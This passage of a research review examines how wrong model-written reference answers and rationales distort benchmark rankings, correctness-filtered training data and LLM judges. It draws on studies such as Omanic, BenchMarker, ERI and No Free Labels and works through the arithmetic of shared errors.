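Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write *Omanic*'s multi-hop questions and the reasoning steps behind them. They divided the questions into a large training set, which no one read in full, and a smaller test set, which people reviewed.

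One question asks which political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-person committees that can be drawn from seven candidates. The reference consists of four smaller questions with their answers: Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*, Shaw was a citizen of Ireland, seven candidates can form 35 committees, and the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 is Fine Gael. These steps correctly lead to Fine Gael, although Shaw was also a British subject, so the second question has another true answer.

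To make such chains, the researchers started from two-step questions in MuSiQue and retrieved related facts from a database derived from Wikipedia. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the facts into new steps, at least one of them mathematical, and merged everything into a four-step question. The model therefore did not have to recall every fact from memory, but it could still misstate a fact, get a calculation wrong or join the steps badly.

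The researchers filtered the training set only for difficulty. Four small models attempted each question, and the researchers discarded it if two or more answered correctly, which removed 3,415 questions and left 10,296. This filter cannot catch wrong answer keys, and it may even keep more of the questions that have them, because a model that gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong. In the worst case, where every discarded question had a correct key, the filter raised the share of wrong keys by a third. The actual effect may be much smaller. If the models were choosing among four options, random guessing would have removed about 26 percent of the questions, close to the 25 percent that the filter removed.

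The test questions got far more attention. Ten trained students spent about 300 hours on 1,172 candidate questions, roughly 15 minutes on each. They checked every step against the linked Wikipedia articles, wrote out the calculations, and judged whether the steps formed a coherent chain. They corrected what they could and dropped the 205 questions that still fell short, leaving 967. Checking the training set at the same pace would have taken more than 2,600 hours.

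The 205 rejected candidates make up 17 percent of the total. If the training questions resemble the candidates, the same share of the 10,296 questions in the training set would be about 1,800. This rough estimate could overstate the number of false references, because reviewers also scored fluency and the plausibility of the wrong options. It could also understate the number, because reviewers repaired some flawed candidates and kept them. The average score for factual accuracy, 4.6 out of 5, covers only the 967 candidates that were kept.

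Gu and colleagues cite training results as evidence that the data is good. After fine-tuning on the unreviewed set, the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 26 to 54 percent on the multiple-choice test, and fine-tuned models gained an average of 7.4 points on six other benchmarks. These gains are relative to the same models before fine-tuning, so they show that the training set helped on balance, but not how many of its steps are wrong or whether a corrected version would have helped more.

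### Flawed questions and model rankings

Some datasets are checked less than either part of Omanic. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found no reported quality control for 23 percent of them. They also used model judges to look for flaws in up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. They examined the questions and answer options, not rationales, but their results are relevant to how much flawed reference material can distort a comparison between models.

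The judges looked for questions that appear online, options that give the answer away, and breaches of 19 rules from education research for writing exam questions. The rules require, for example, that a question be clear and have one best answer. To test the judges, the researchers assembled 8,042 human judgements. The best single judge agreed moderately with people on writing errors in research benchmarks (kappa 0.53), so the counts that follow are estimates.

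In seven of the 12 benchmarks, the judges found at least two writing errors in more than 90 percent of the questions. Benchmarks drawn from student exams had far fewer writing errors than benchmarks written by crowdworkers or programs. On average, ten models scored 75 percent on questions with two or more writing errors and 83 percent on the others.

Removing the questions with writing errors also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random caused smaller shifts. But the new top three were within one percentage point of each other, so the flaws mainly affected the order of models that already had similar scores. Removing questions that appeared online, or those with giveaway options, did not change the ranking.

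Balepur and colleagues also found that attempts to improve a benchmark can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, with extra wrong options written by models. The estimated share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10 percent in MMLU to 22 percent in MMLU-Pro. In one question about how much an atomic number changes, the keyed answer is "zero", but a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. Newer models asked to repair flawed questions from another benchmark, TruthfulQA, introduced at least one new error in 56 to 68 percent of cases. Corrected references therefore need checking too. Zhai and colleagues had experts make the final decision on each repair and models audit the result.

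### Tracing errors to a cause

An inspection can show that a reference is wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of why the reference is wrong or what harm the error does. The lower scores on badly written questions in *BenchMarker* might come from the writing, or those questions might be harder for other reasons. *HLE-Verified* makes a better comparison because the same models answered the same questions before and after correction.

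Even there, the size of the gain has two plausible explanations. After correction, the revised questions were easier than the benchmark as a whole. GPT-5.2 answered 52 percent of them correctly, compared with 43 percent overall. One explanation is that the questions were originally screened for difficulty. An easy question with a wrong key could pass as hard because models that answered it correctly were marked wrong, and it would look easy only once the key was corrected.

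The other explanation is that the corrections are biased toward the models' answers. Models helped find suspicious questions and proposed repairs, and reviewers may have been less likely to notice a wrong key when the models' answers matched it. That would inflate the gain even if every correction was right. If reviewers also accepted some mistaken repairs because several models supported them, part of the gain would be spurious. The researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, but that model gained no more than its competitors, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it in particular. To separate the two explanations, experts who had not seen any model's answers could solve a random sample of the revised questions.

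These inspections cannot show whether people or models write better references. Humanity's Last Exam has human-written solutions to research-level questions, while Omanic has model-written chains built on facts from a database. The two datasets also differ in difficulty, subject and how long reviewers spent on each question, any of which could explain a difference in error rates. In a fair test, people and models would write rationales for the same questions, and reviewers would judge them without knowing the source.

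The 519 questions with a sound problem and answer but a defective rationale would be useful for measuring the harm such rationales do. Both the original rationales and the corrected ones from Zhai and colleagues are public. Researchers could give a judge each version, or train a separate model on each, and any consistent difference would come from the rationale, since the problem and answer stay the same.

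## How reference errors change scores and filtered data: the arithmetic

Given a few error rates, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how faulty references distort a ranking of models and how many invalid rationales pass a correctness filter. It is harder to know which error rates are realistic, especially how often the model that wrote a reference makes the same mistakes as the model being tested.

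### A ranking in the wrong order

Suppose two models are tested on a benchmark where 10 percent of the items have a wrong reference answer and the grader always follows the reference.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the sound items (90% of the test) | 91% | 92% |
| Right on the faulty items (10% of the test) | 30% | 70% |
| Gives the reference's wrong answer on the faulty items | 60% | 5% |
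| True accuracy | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| Measured accuracy | 87.9% | 83.3% |

Model B is better on both kinds of item, and its true accuracy is 4.9 points higher than Model A's. The benchmark scores it 4.6 points lower because it credits Model A for repeating the reference's mistakes and marks some of Model B's correct answers wrong.

In general, let *e* be the share of faulty items, *s* a model's accuracy on the sound items, *r* its accuracy on the faulty ones, and *m* the rate at which it matches the faulty references. Then

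true accuracy = (1 − *e*)*s* + *er*,

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*s* + *em*.

The score is therefore off by *e*(*m* − *r*). If this quantity is the same for both models, the gap between them is unaffected. Otherwise Model A comes out ahead whenever

*m*(A) − *m*(B) > [(1 − *e*)/*e*] × [*s*(B) − *s*(A)].

Here the right-hand side is 9 × 1 point, so Model A needs to match the faulty references only 9 points more often than Model B, and in the illustration it matches them 55 points more often. If Model B had led by 5 points on the sound items, Model A would have needed a margin of 45 points. Reversals are therefore mainly a danger when models have similar scores, as they usually do at the top of a leaderboard.

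The calculation assumes that each item has one right answer and that each response gets full credit or none. A judge that sometimes overrules a bad reference would reduce the distortion.

### When the order survives

Reference errors are much less harmful when they have nothing to do with the models' own errors. Suppose that each model has the same accuracy *a* on sound and faulty items, and that a model's wrong answer coincides with the reference's wrong answer with probability *c*. Measured accuracy is then

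(1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*)*c*,

which rises with *a* as long as *e*(1 + *c*) is below 1. The better model still gets the higher score. With 10 percent faulty references and *c* = 1/3, the chance of two random wrong choices coinciding on a four-option question, a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 4.3. On a small test, sampling noise could still swap two close models, but the errors don't favour either of them.

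*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, supports this with a simulation of errors by its model judge. Its developers flipped the judge's labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on observed disagreement and at higher ones. The rankings barely changed, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The developers add that these results "do not rule out systematic bias", which random flips cannot imitate. In a real case, the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam left the models in the same order on the full benchmark.

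In another benchmark, the ranking did change. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected a subset of BIRD, a test for systems that turn plain-language questions into database queries, and found that the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one. CHESS gained points on 26 questions and lost them on 4, while SFT CodeS-15B gained points on 9 and lost them on 3. On three questions CodeS lost the point and CHESS gained it, so CodeS had matched the faulty annotation and CHESS had not. There is no indication that a model wrote these annotations, but errors in model-written references would change scores in the same way.

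### How often models share errors

The illustration depends on Model A making the same mistakes as the reference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models from two public leaderboards chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. Among 71 models on HELM, this rate averaged 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

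The HELM figure is high enough to reverse the ranking in the illustration. Model A is wrong on 70 percent of the faulty items and Model B on 30 percent. If 60 percent of each model's wrong answers match the reference's, Model A matches the reference on 42 percent of the faulty items and Model B on 18 percent. The difference is 24 points, and 9 would be enough to reverse the ranking.

Some of the measured agreement is to be expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, which makes random choice a low baseline. Faulty answer keys also inflate the figures, because two models that both give the true answer to a mislabelled question count as sharing an error. This could partly explain why Kim and colleagues found more agreement between more accurate models, since mislabelled questions account for a larger share of a strong model's "errors". It less naturally explains their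 other finding, that models from the same company or with the same base architecture agree more even after accounting for accuracy.

They also used one model's answers as, in effect, a silver answer key, graded the other models against it, and compared the scores with those from the real key. Whichever model supplied the key, the scores were too high for models less accurate than it, often most of all for related ones. The scores were too low for models more accurate than it, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the key is wrong.

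Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the ranking of two models reversed when a model's own knowledge replaced the answer key as the reference. Qwen2.5-72B, judging free-text answers without a key, marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with a key, Llama was ahead by 51 percent to 41.

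To see whether this was typical, they needed a measure of similarity that high accuracy alone would not inflate, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. It uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so two models that err in different ways count as dissimilar. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores. The correlation remained after controlling for the models' accuracy, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The results are correlational, and faulty keys may again account for some of that trend.

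*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on references. Seven models wrote benchmarks and then took them. The study divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, so that 1 means average, and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-made benchmark. On benchmarks the models had written themselves, their ratios were higher by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

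Yuan and colleagues then isolated the effect of wrong labels by keeping human-written questions and replacing only the answer key with the model's own answers. That alone produced gains of 0.092 and 0.055. The model's writing style and choice of topics contributed much less. Most of the advantage therefore came from the model making the same mistakes when it was tested as when it produced the answer key.

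### The defence of the ERI benchmark

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) defend model-written references unusually explicitly in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*. ERI has 57,750 questions with answers, covering nine fields of engineering and tasks from definitions to design. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and the reference answers. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, rated a random tenth of them for quality, and no engineer checked them against codes or standards.

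Seven models then answered a sample of more than 5,000 questions. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, were given the reference with each response and scored the response from 1 to 5. GPT-5 had the highest average score at 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (4.31) and DeepSeek V3.1 (4.30). Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest at 2.96.

Naser and colleagues recognise that this could be circular and give four arguments in response. The first is that ERI measures relative performance, and that systematic errors in the references "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings". This is roughly true when the references' errors are unrelated to the models' errors. But a systematic error is the kind that another model may share, and then it affects the models unequally. The corrections to BIRD show this happening with real systems.

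Whether reference errors matter for ERI depends on how many references are wrong. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.17 points. If 10 percent of the references were faulty, and each one shifted the comparison in GPT-5's favour by 1.7 points, they would account for the whole lead. To account for GPT-5's lead of 1.52 points over Llama 3.1 8B, each would have to shift the comparison by about 15 points, which is impossible on a five-point scale. Reference errors could therefore change the order of the top models but are unlikely to change the broad division between strong and small models. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about machine translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each came first on the benchmark it had written and graded, but using such models to benchmark open-source ones remained reliable when the difference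 in quality was large.

The second argument is that the reference writer, the tested models and the judges "share no training pipeline". This is hard to accept because GPT-5 Mini wrote the references, GPT-5 was one of the tested models and GPT-4.1 Mini was one of the judges, and all three are OpenAI models. Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and a tested model. How much training data or method the OpenAI models share isn't public, but Kim and colleagues' results give reason to expect more shared errors within a company than between companies.

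Even a strict separation of companies would help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the answer is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent, both would accept the same 0.5 percent if their errors were independent. The maximum is 5 percent, which occurs when the first model makes all of the second model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written verdicts of 15 open-weight models. At that correlation, both models would accept 2.1 percent of false claims, four times the rate for independent models.

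In a test that used verdicts read from models' internal activations, the correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the activations, that rate rose slightly. The two models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

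### Agreement as evidence

ERI's third argument is based on agreement among models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8 percent of the items, and Naser and colleagues infer that the references for these items are sound. They reason that if a reference had been wrong, at least one of the three models would have departed from it and lost marks.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often all three models agree with a wrong reference, which nobody has measured for ERI. Suppose again that 10 percent of the references are faulty. If the models all score 4 or more on 15 percent of those, faulty references make up 2.2 percent of the agreed items (1.5 out of 68.8). If they do so on half of them, the share is 7.3 percent. Both shares are below 10 percent, but the second is only a little below. Agreement also gives no evidence that the references for the remaining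 31 percent of items are sound.

Results from other tasks suggest that agreement between strong models deserves limited trust. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with the majority view of 100 people as the key. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth,

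*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation],

gives 2.2 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected from independent voters. When they were unanimous they were right 91 percent of the time, a good rate but far from the 99.99 percent that independence would imply. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so errors may be less correlated on clear-cut engineering questions.

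The format of the questions matters too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found no question that all 52 models got wrong among 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. When Chen removed the options and asked for free responses, every model failed the same 10 of 79 questions. In mathematics, 67 models all failed the same 5 percent of problems. Models that all fail a question may still give different answers, and their disagreement would then expose a bad reference. But reassuring figures from multiple-choice tests shouldn't be assumed to hold for ERI, whose questions are open-ended.

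There is also some evidence that models from rival companies choose the same wrong answers. In a small exploratory check, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong answers as the two smaller of three Claude models more often than expected by chance.

### The 1.7 percent bound

Naser and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the share of hallucinated references. They reason that when a reference is hallucinated, a strong model will answer correctly and lose marks for it. They conclude that at most about 1.7 percent of the references are hallucinated, because the frontier models scored 3 or below on only 1.7 percent of the items.

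If that limit holds, GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is secure, because each faulty reference would have to shift the comparison by 10 points to erase it. But the method can only find references that the strong models disagree with. If the models make the same error as the reference, they score well and the item isn't flagged. Let *d* be the share of faulty references that produce low scores. If every flagged item is faulty, the true share of faulty references is 1.7 percent divided by *d*, which is 1.7 percent if the method catches all of them, 3.4 percent if it catches half, and 10 percent if it catches about one in six. Some flagged items are probably just difficult and have sound references, which would lower the estimate. The 1.7 percent is therefore the share of suspicious items, not an upper limit on the error rate.

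Naser and colleagues also report that small models outscored frontier models on fewer than 0.1 percent of the items. This comparison would reveal errors that GPT-5 Mini shares with small models but not with large ones. It would miss errors that GPT-5 Mini shares with GPT-5, which are the more likely problem for this benchmark, because GPT-5 would score high on those items and small models would not outscore it.

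GPT-5 may still deserve its first place. A fairly easy test would be to have another company's model write new references for the same questions and see whether the lead changes. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts validate a sample of the items, which would be better still, because researchers can also use a human-labelled sample to correct the scores.

### What a correctness filter keeps

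Invalid rationales can get into training data even without shared mistakes, because a correctness filter keeps any rationale that ends at the keyed answer. The more often invalid rationales do so, the lower the quality of the filtered data.

Let *v* be the share of generated rationales that are valid, and assume that these always reach the keyed answer. Let *g* be the probability that an invalid rationale reaches it too. The filter keeps all the valid rationales and a fraction *g* of the invalid ones, so the valid share afterwards is

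*v* / [*v* + (1 − *v*)*g*].

For illustration, take 1,000 rationales of which 300 are valid.

| Chance that an invalid rationale hits the key (*g*) | Valid kept | Invalid kept | Valid share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (an open question with many possible answers) | 300 | 35 | 90% |
| 0.2 (a blind guess among five options) | 300 | 140 | 68% |
| 0.5 (a blind guess at yes or no) | 300 | 350 | 46% |
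| 1 (the prompt shows the answer) | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Filtering multiplies the odds of invalid to valid rationales by *g*. At *g* = 0.05 the filter cuts these odds by a factor of 20, and at *g* = 0.5 it only halves them. At *g* = 1 it does nothing, because every rationale ends at the answer the model was given.

Every row has the same number of valid rationales. Showing the answer yields a larger dataset, but here all the additional examples are invalid. In practice, seeing the answer might also help the model reason, which would raise *v*. To match the filtered data in the top row, showing the answer would have to raise the valid share from 30 to 90 percent.

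The self-taught reasoner falls between these cases because it shows the answer only after a failed attempt. With one attempt at each of 1,000 questions and *g* = 0.05, the blind round keeps 335 rationales. The model then sees the answers to the other 665 questions. If 30 percent of its new rationales are valid, a generous assumption since it has just failed these questions, the combined set of 1,000 has about 500 valid rationales, and the hinted round has lowered the valid share from 90 to 50 percent.

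### The StrategyQA figures

The formula also works backwards. In the StrategyQA audit, 59 percent of the solutions had the right answer and about 11 percent had valid rationales, so

*g* = (0.59 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.54.

That is close to a coin toss, so filtering raised the valid share only from 11 to 19 percent. The estimate doesn't depend much on how strict the grader was. Even if 30 percent of the right answers really had valid rationales, *g* would be 0.50.

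The number of answer options alone does not determine *g*, because shortcuts can also lead to answers that are hard to guess. The only safe way to find *g* is to check a sample of the rationales.

The formula gives the right valid share for a pool of rationales even if some questions are much harder than others. It can overestimate that share when a developer samples until every question has one rationale that passes. Suppose that *g* = 0.5 and that 55 percent of rationales are valid on half of the questions but only 5 percent on the rest. Among all the rationales that pass, 46 percent are valid, as before. Keeping one per question lowers this to 40 percent, because the hard questions then contribute as many examples as the easy ones.

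Validity does seem to vary this much in practice. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* describes building a clean training set for StrategyQA by checking up to 20 solutions per question until one passed as valid. This produced examples for 1,318 of the 1,603 questions, or 82 percent. If every solution had the same 11 percent chance of being valid, about 91 percent of the questions should have yielded one.

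The assumption that valid rationales always pass the filter holds only if the answer key is right. When the key is wrong, a valid rationale ends at the true answer and the filter discards it, so every rationale that survives for that question is invalid. Sampling more solutions doesn't help, because it only gives the model more chances to reach the wrong answer. The problem gets worse if the same model writes both the key and the rationales, because a model that repeats its mistakes will produce more rationales that match the wrong key.

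## Experiments on model judges given right and wrong references

The arithmetic above assumed a grader that always follows its reference, but model judges are less predictable. Researchers test them by changing the reference while keeping the question and the response the same, then seeing how the verdicts change.

### How much a good reference helps

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* measured how much references help model judges on tasks without an answer key, such as writing a summary to given instructions. GPT-4o wrote the references. Eleven open models, from Mistral-7B to Qwen-2.5-72B, compared 1,385 pairs of responses from five datasets, and a verdict counted as right if it matched the human annotators' preference. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because judges can favour a response because of its position.

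The judges agreed with the annotators 72.3 percent of the time with a standard prompt and no reference, and 79.1 percent of the time with a reference and detailed instructions for using it. Some of this gain came from better instructions, since the researchers' own prompt reached 73.7 percent without a reference. The reference added the other 5.4 points or so. An older prompt that included the GPT-4o reference but gave little guidance on using it reached only 74.0 percent, so a reference seems to help much more when the judge has clear instructions for it.

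Weak judges gained the most from references. Llama-3-8B improved from 72.3 percent with the researchers' own reference-free prompt to 77.5 percent with a reference, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6 to 85.9 and Qwen-2.5-14B lost almost a point. GPT-4o gained less than a point from references it had written itself. One would expect this pattern if references mainly supply knowledge that the judge lacks.

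References from weaker models did not lower scores on average. Llama-3.1-70B scored 85.6 percent on four of the datasets with GPT-4o's references, 85.0 with those from a 12-billion-parameter model, and 83.4 with those from a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper gives the score without a reference as 83.2 in one place and 80.3 in another, so the benefit of the weakest references could be about three points or almost nothing.

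The researchers also tested whether correcting a reference helps. They chose 23 cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, out of 319 in a dataset designed to mislead judges, and an expert revised the references without seeing the responses. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8 to 88.4 percent, or about five more correct verdicts. But almost any change to the references could have raised its score, because it had judged all 23 cases wrongly before. The results for GPT-4.1, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B are better evidence because the researchers didn't choose the cases based on these judges' mistakes. Each gained about six correct verdicts, equal to roughly a quarter of the revised cases.

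The better grading also improved training. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct judge its own outputs, then trained it to prefer the ones it rated highest. After training, it scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, if it had judged with references, and 67.5 if it had judged without them.

### Human-written and model-written references

When Zheng and colleagues proposed reference-guided grading, they had the judge write its own reference answer. Inflection AI later noted that many of the reference answers in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, were wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) asked how a judge can correctly grade answers to a question if it cannot answer the question and has no correct reference.

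The experiments used MT-Bench, with its faulty references corrected, and 160 added questions on business and finance, with solutions written by human experts. People labelled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. Model judges then graded the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference that was human-written, wrong or random.

The judges' agreement with the annotators (kappa) was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with verified references from GPT-4o, and 0.21 with wrong references. Whether the reference was right therefore mattered much more than who had written it. The small advantage of human references over verified model-written ones may be partly an artefact, because the annotators also graded against the human reference and were told to treat it as correct even if they noticed an error. This made a judge using the same text more likely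 to agree with them.

A judge's own unverified answers helped as references only on questions it could already answer. With its own answers as references, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.86 on questions it could answer to 0.16 on questions it could not. An average over a whole benchmark can hide this drop if the judge knows most of the answers. Krumdick and colleagues point out that such a judge is least reliable on the hardest questions, and that a weak judge becomes less useful as the models it grades get stronger.

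### Judges that follow their own mistakes

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at judges that use their own answers as references. Three models answered up to 100 questions from each of 21 tasks. The judges were eleven generally stronger models from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families, which answered the same questions. Each judge then graded the three models' responses with and without its own answers in the prompt.

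Without a reference, the judges marked too many responses as correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points when averaged over three of the datasets. Seeing their own answers made them stricter, which helped when those answers were right. On MMLU-Pro, when the judge had the right answer and the response was wrong, the judges' scores rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97, where 1 is perfect.

The judge graded less accurately when its own answer was wrong, marking correct responses wrong because they didn't match it. This happened even though the prompt told the judge to solve the question independently before comparing answers. That instruction offers little protection, since a model may well repeat a mistake it has just made.

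A simple model shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a judge accepts a response only if the final answer matches its own. Let *a* be the share of questions the judge answers correctly, and let *u* be the probability, when the judge is wrong, that the response is wrong in a different way. The share of correct verdicts is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

The second term covers responses that the judge correctly rejects for a wrong reason. If *u* is 0.3, a judge that knows 80 percent of the answers grades 86 percent of responses correctly, and one that knows 40 percent grades 58 percent correctly. On yes/no questions, *u* is zero because any two wrong answers are the same, so the judge grades exactly as accurately as it answers.

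On MMLU-Pro, using its own answers as references improved a judge's grading only if it could answer more than about half of the questions correctly, though Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets. They also measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading a response to it correctly, controlling for whether the response was right. This correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset without self-written references, and above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 with them. A developer who uses self-written references can therefore choose a judge by its accuracy on the task, but the judge's own errors will carry over into its grades.

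### Judges that ignore the reference

A judge can also make the opposite mistake. In one example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is "Bing Russell", the name of an actor, and the response gives the same answer. A judge that follows the reference should accept it, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the true answer is Shere Khan.

The example comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 judges on about 3,450 questions from four factual question sets. For each question, the team made a second, false reference. In a *random swap*, the false reference was the answer to another question, but of the same type, such as a person or a number. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that could pass for a right one. The team discarded any plausible swap that one of the judges took for the true answer.

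They also had GPT-4o write one response that gave the true answer and another that gave the false one. Each judge graded both responses against both references. A verdict counted as accurate if it accepted the response that matched the reference or rejected the one that did not, even when the reference was false.

GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 98.5 percent with the original references, 49.8 percent after random swaps, and 77.1 percent after plausible swaps. GPT-5 lost only about two points after random swaps and one after plausible swaps. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

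The judges behaved in very different ways that these averages don't show. The table shows how often four of the judges accepted each response on SciQ when the reference was false. The figures for accepting the true answer are 100 minus the reported rate of correct rejections.

| Judge | Accepts the false answer that matches the reference (random / plausible swap) | Accepts the true answer that contradicts the reference (random / plausible swap) |
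|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% / 100% | 8% / 4% |
| GPT-4o | 14% / 61% | 15% / 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47% / 97% | 77% / 59% |
| Qwen-3-4B, with reasoning | 93% / 96% | 76% / 22% |

GPT-5 almost always followed the reference. After random swaps, GPT-4o rejected most responses, whether they gave the true answer or the swapped one, as if a response had to match both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B often accepted the true answer even though it contradicted the reference, and the small reasoning model usually accepted either answer.

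Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as a failure because the judge was instructed to grade against it. They argue that judges should follow the reference because facts change after a model is trained and because some datasets contain deliberately counterfactual answers. If the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, ignoring the reference leads to incorrect grades.

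When a reference is wrong, a judge that follows it will grade answers wrongly. GPT-5 comes closest to the grader assumed in the earlier calculation, which rewards a model for repeating the reference's mistake and penalises one that gives the true answer. GPT-4o's behaviour after random swaps distorts a ranking less, because neither model gets credit for the item. Qwen-2.5-72B would partly correct for a wildly wrong reference, but after a plausible swap it accepted more of the false answers than of the true ones. A high score for following references is therefore a good sign only if the references have been checked and are right.

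In a milder case of the same disagreement, from *No Free Labels*, a wrong reference mixed up annuities and individual retirement accounts, two ways Americans save for retirement. GPT-4o noted the mistake and accepted a response that defined both correctly. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o overrule wrong references several times, even though the prompt stated that the reference was always correct. They never saw the other judges do so.

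### What decides whether the judge follows

Grading accuracy depends mainly on whether the reference contradicts the judge's own answer. Lee and colleagues tested this by finding questions on which a judge's answer differed from the original reference, then using the judge's answer as the new reference. Grading accuracy was almost the same with either reference. The judges could follow the instructions when the replacement agreed with their own answer.

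The strength of the conflict matters too. Judges departed from the reference more often after random swaps than after plausible ones, and more often when the false answer was a famous person than an obscure one. They also departed from it more often on questions about permanent facts than on questions about things that change quickly. This is reassuring, because the judges followed the reference more often on the topics where their own knowledge was most likely to be out of date.

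Instructions had a smaller effect. On SciQ, random reference swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 48.7 points, but by only 34.1 points when it was told to base its verdict solely on the reference. Showing it worked examples with swapped references made almost no difference on that dataset.

These results suggest that judges are worst at catching the errors most likely to occur in model-written references. Wrong references written by models are usually plausible, and Kim and colleagues found that models often share errors, especially if they come from the same company. A judge that shares the writer's error has no basis for rejecting the reference. The problem is most severe when a judge uses its own answer as the reference, because the reference will then rarely conflict with the judge's knowledge.

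The judge's resistance to wrong references is more useful against gross errors, such as a reference attached to the wrong question. Developers could look for these errors by having several judges answer each question without seeing the reference, then reading the items where all the judges disagree with the reference. This check would miss errors in the reference that all the judges also make.

### References that leave out right answers

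A correct reference can also mislead a judge. Suppose the question is "Which country is on the Pacific coast of South America?" and the reference is "Peru". A response of "Chile" is right, but a judge that only compares it with the reference will mark it wrong.

Giving the judge evidence about the question should help, because a judge that can look up Chile's coastline does not need the reference to include it. The judge in *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, checks facts against dated evidence instead of the reference response. The benchmark's developers also tested the judge against human ratings.

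The grading instructions can make an incomplete reference more or less harmful. The best-performing prompt in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tells the judge to discourage material that goes beyond the reference. This is sensible when responses are padded, but a response could lose marks for a relevant fact missing from the reference. The human annotators for *No Free Labels* were instead told to accept additional information unless the reference showed it to be obviously wrong.

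### Answers and rationales as references

Most of the detailed evidence on when judges follow a reference comes from reference answers, not rationales. The swapped-reference results all concern short answers, such as a name, a number or a scientific term. A judge can easily compare a wrong name with the one it expected, but it is much more likely to miss a false step in the middle of a long solution. GPT-4o's tendency to overrule "Bing Russell" is therefore weak evidence that it would overrule a bad derivation.

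The self-written references on mathematics and multiple-choice questions included reasoning. One example from Lin and colleagues shows the calculation of how many apples Leo has left before the answer. But the prompt limited the judge to considering whether the final answer was correct, so a false step in the reference would have affected the grade only if it changed the reference's answer or led the judge to miscalculate.

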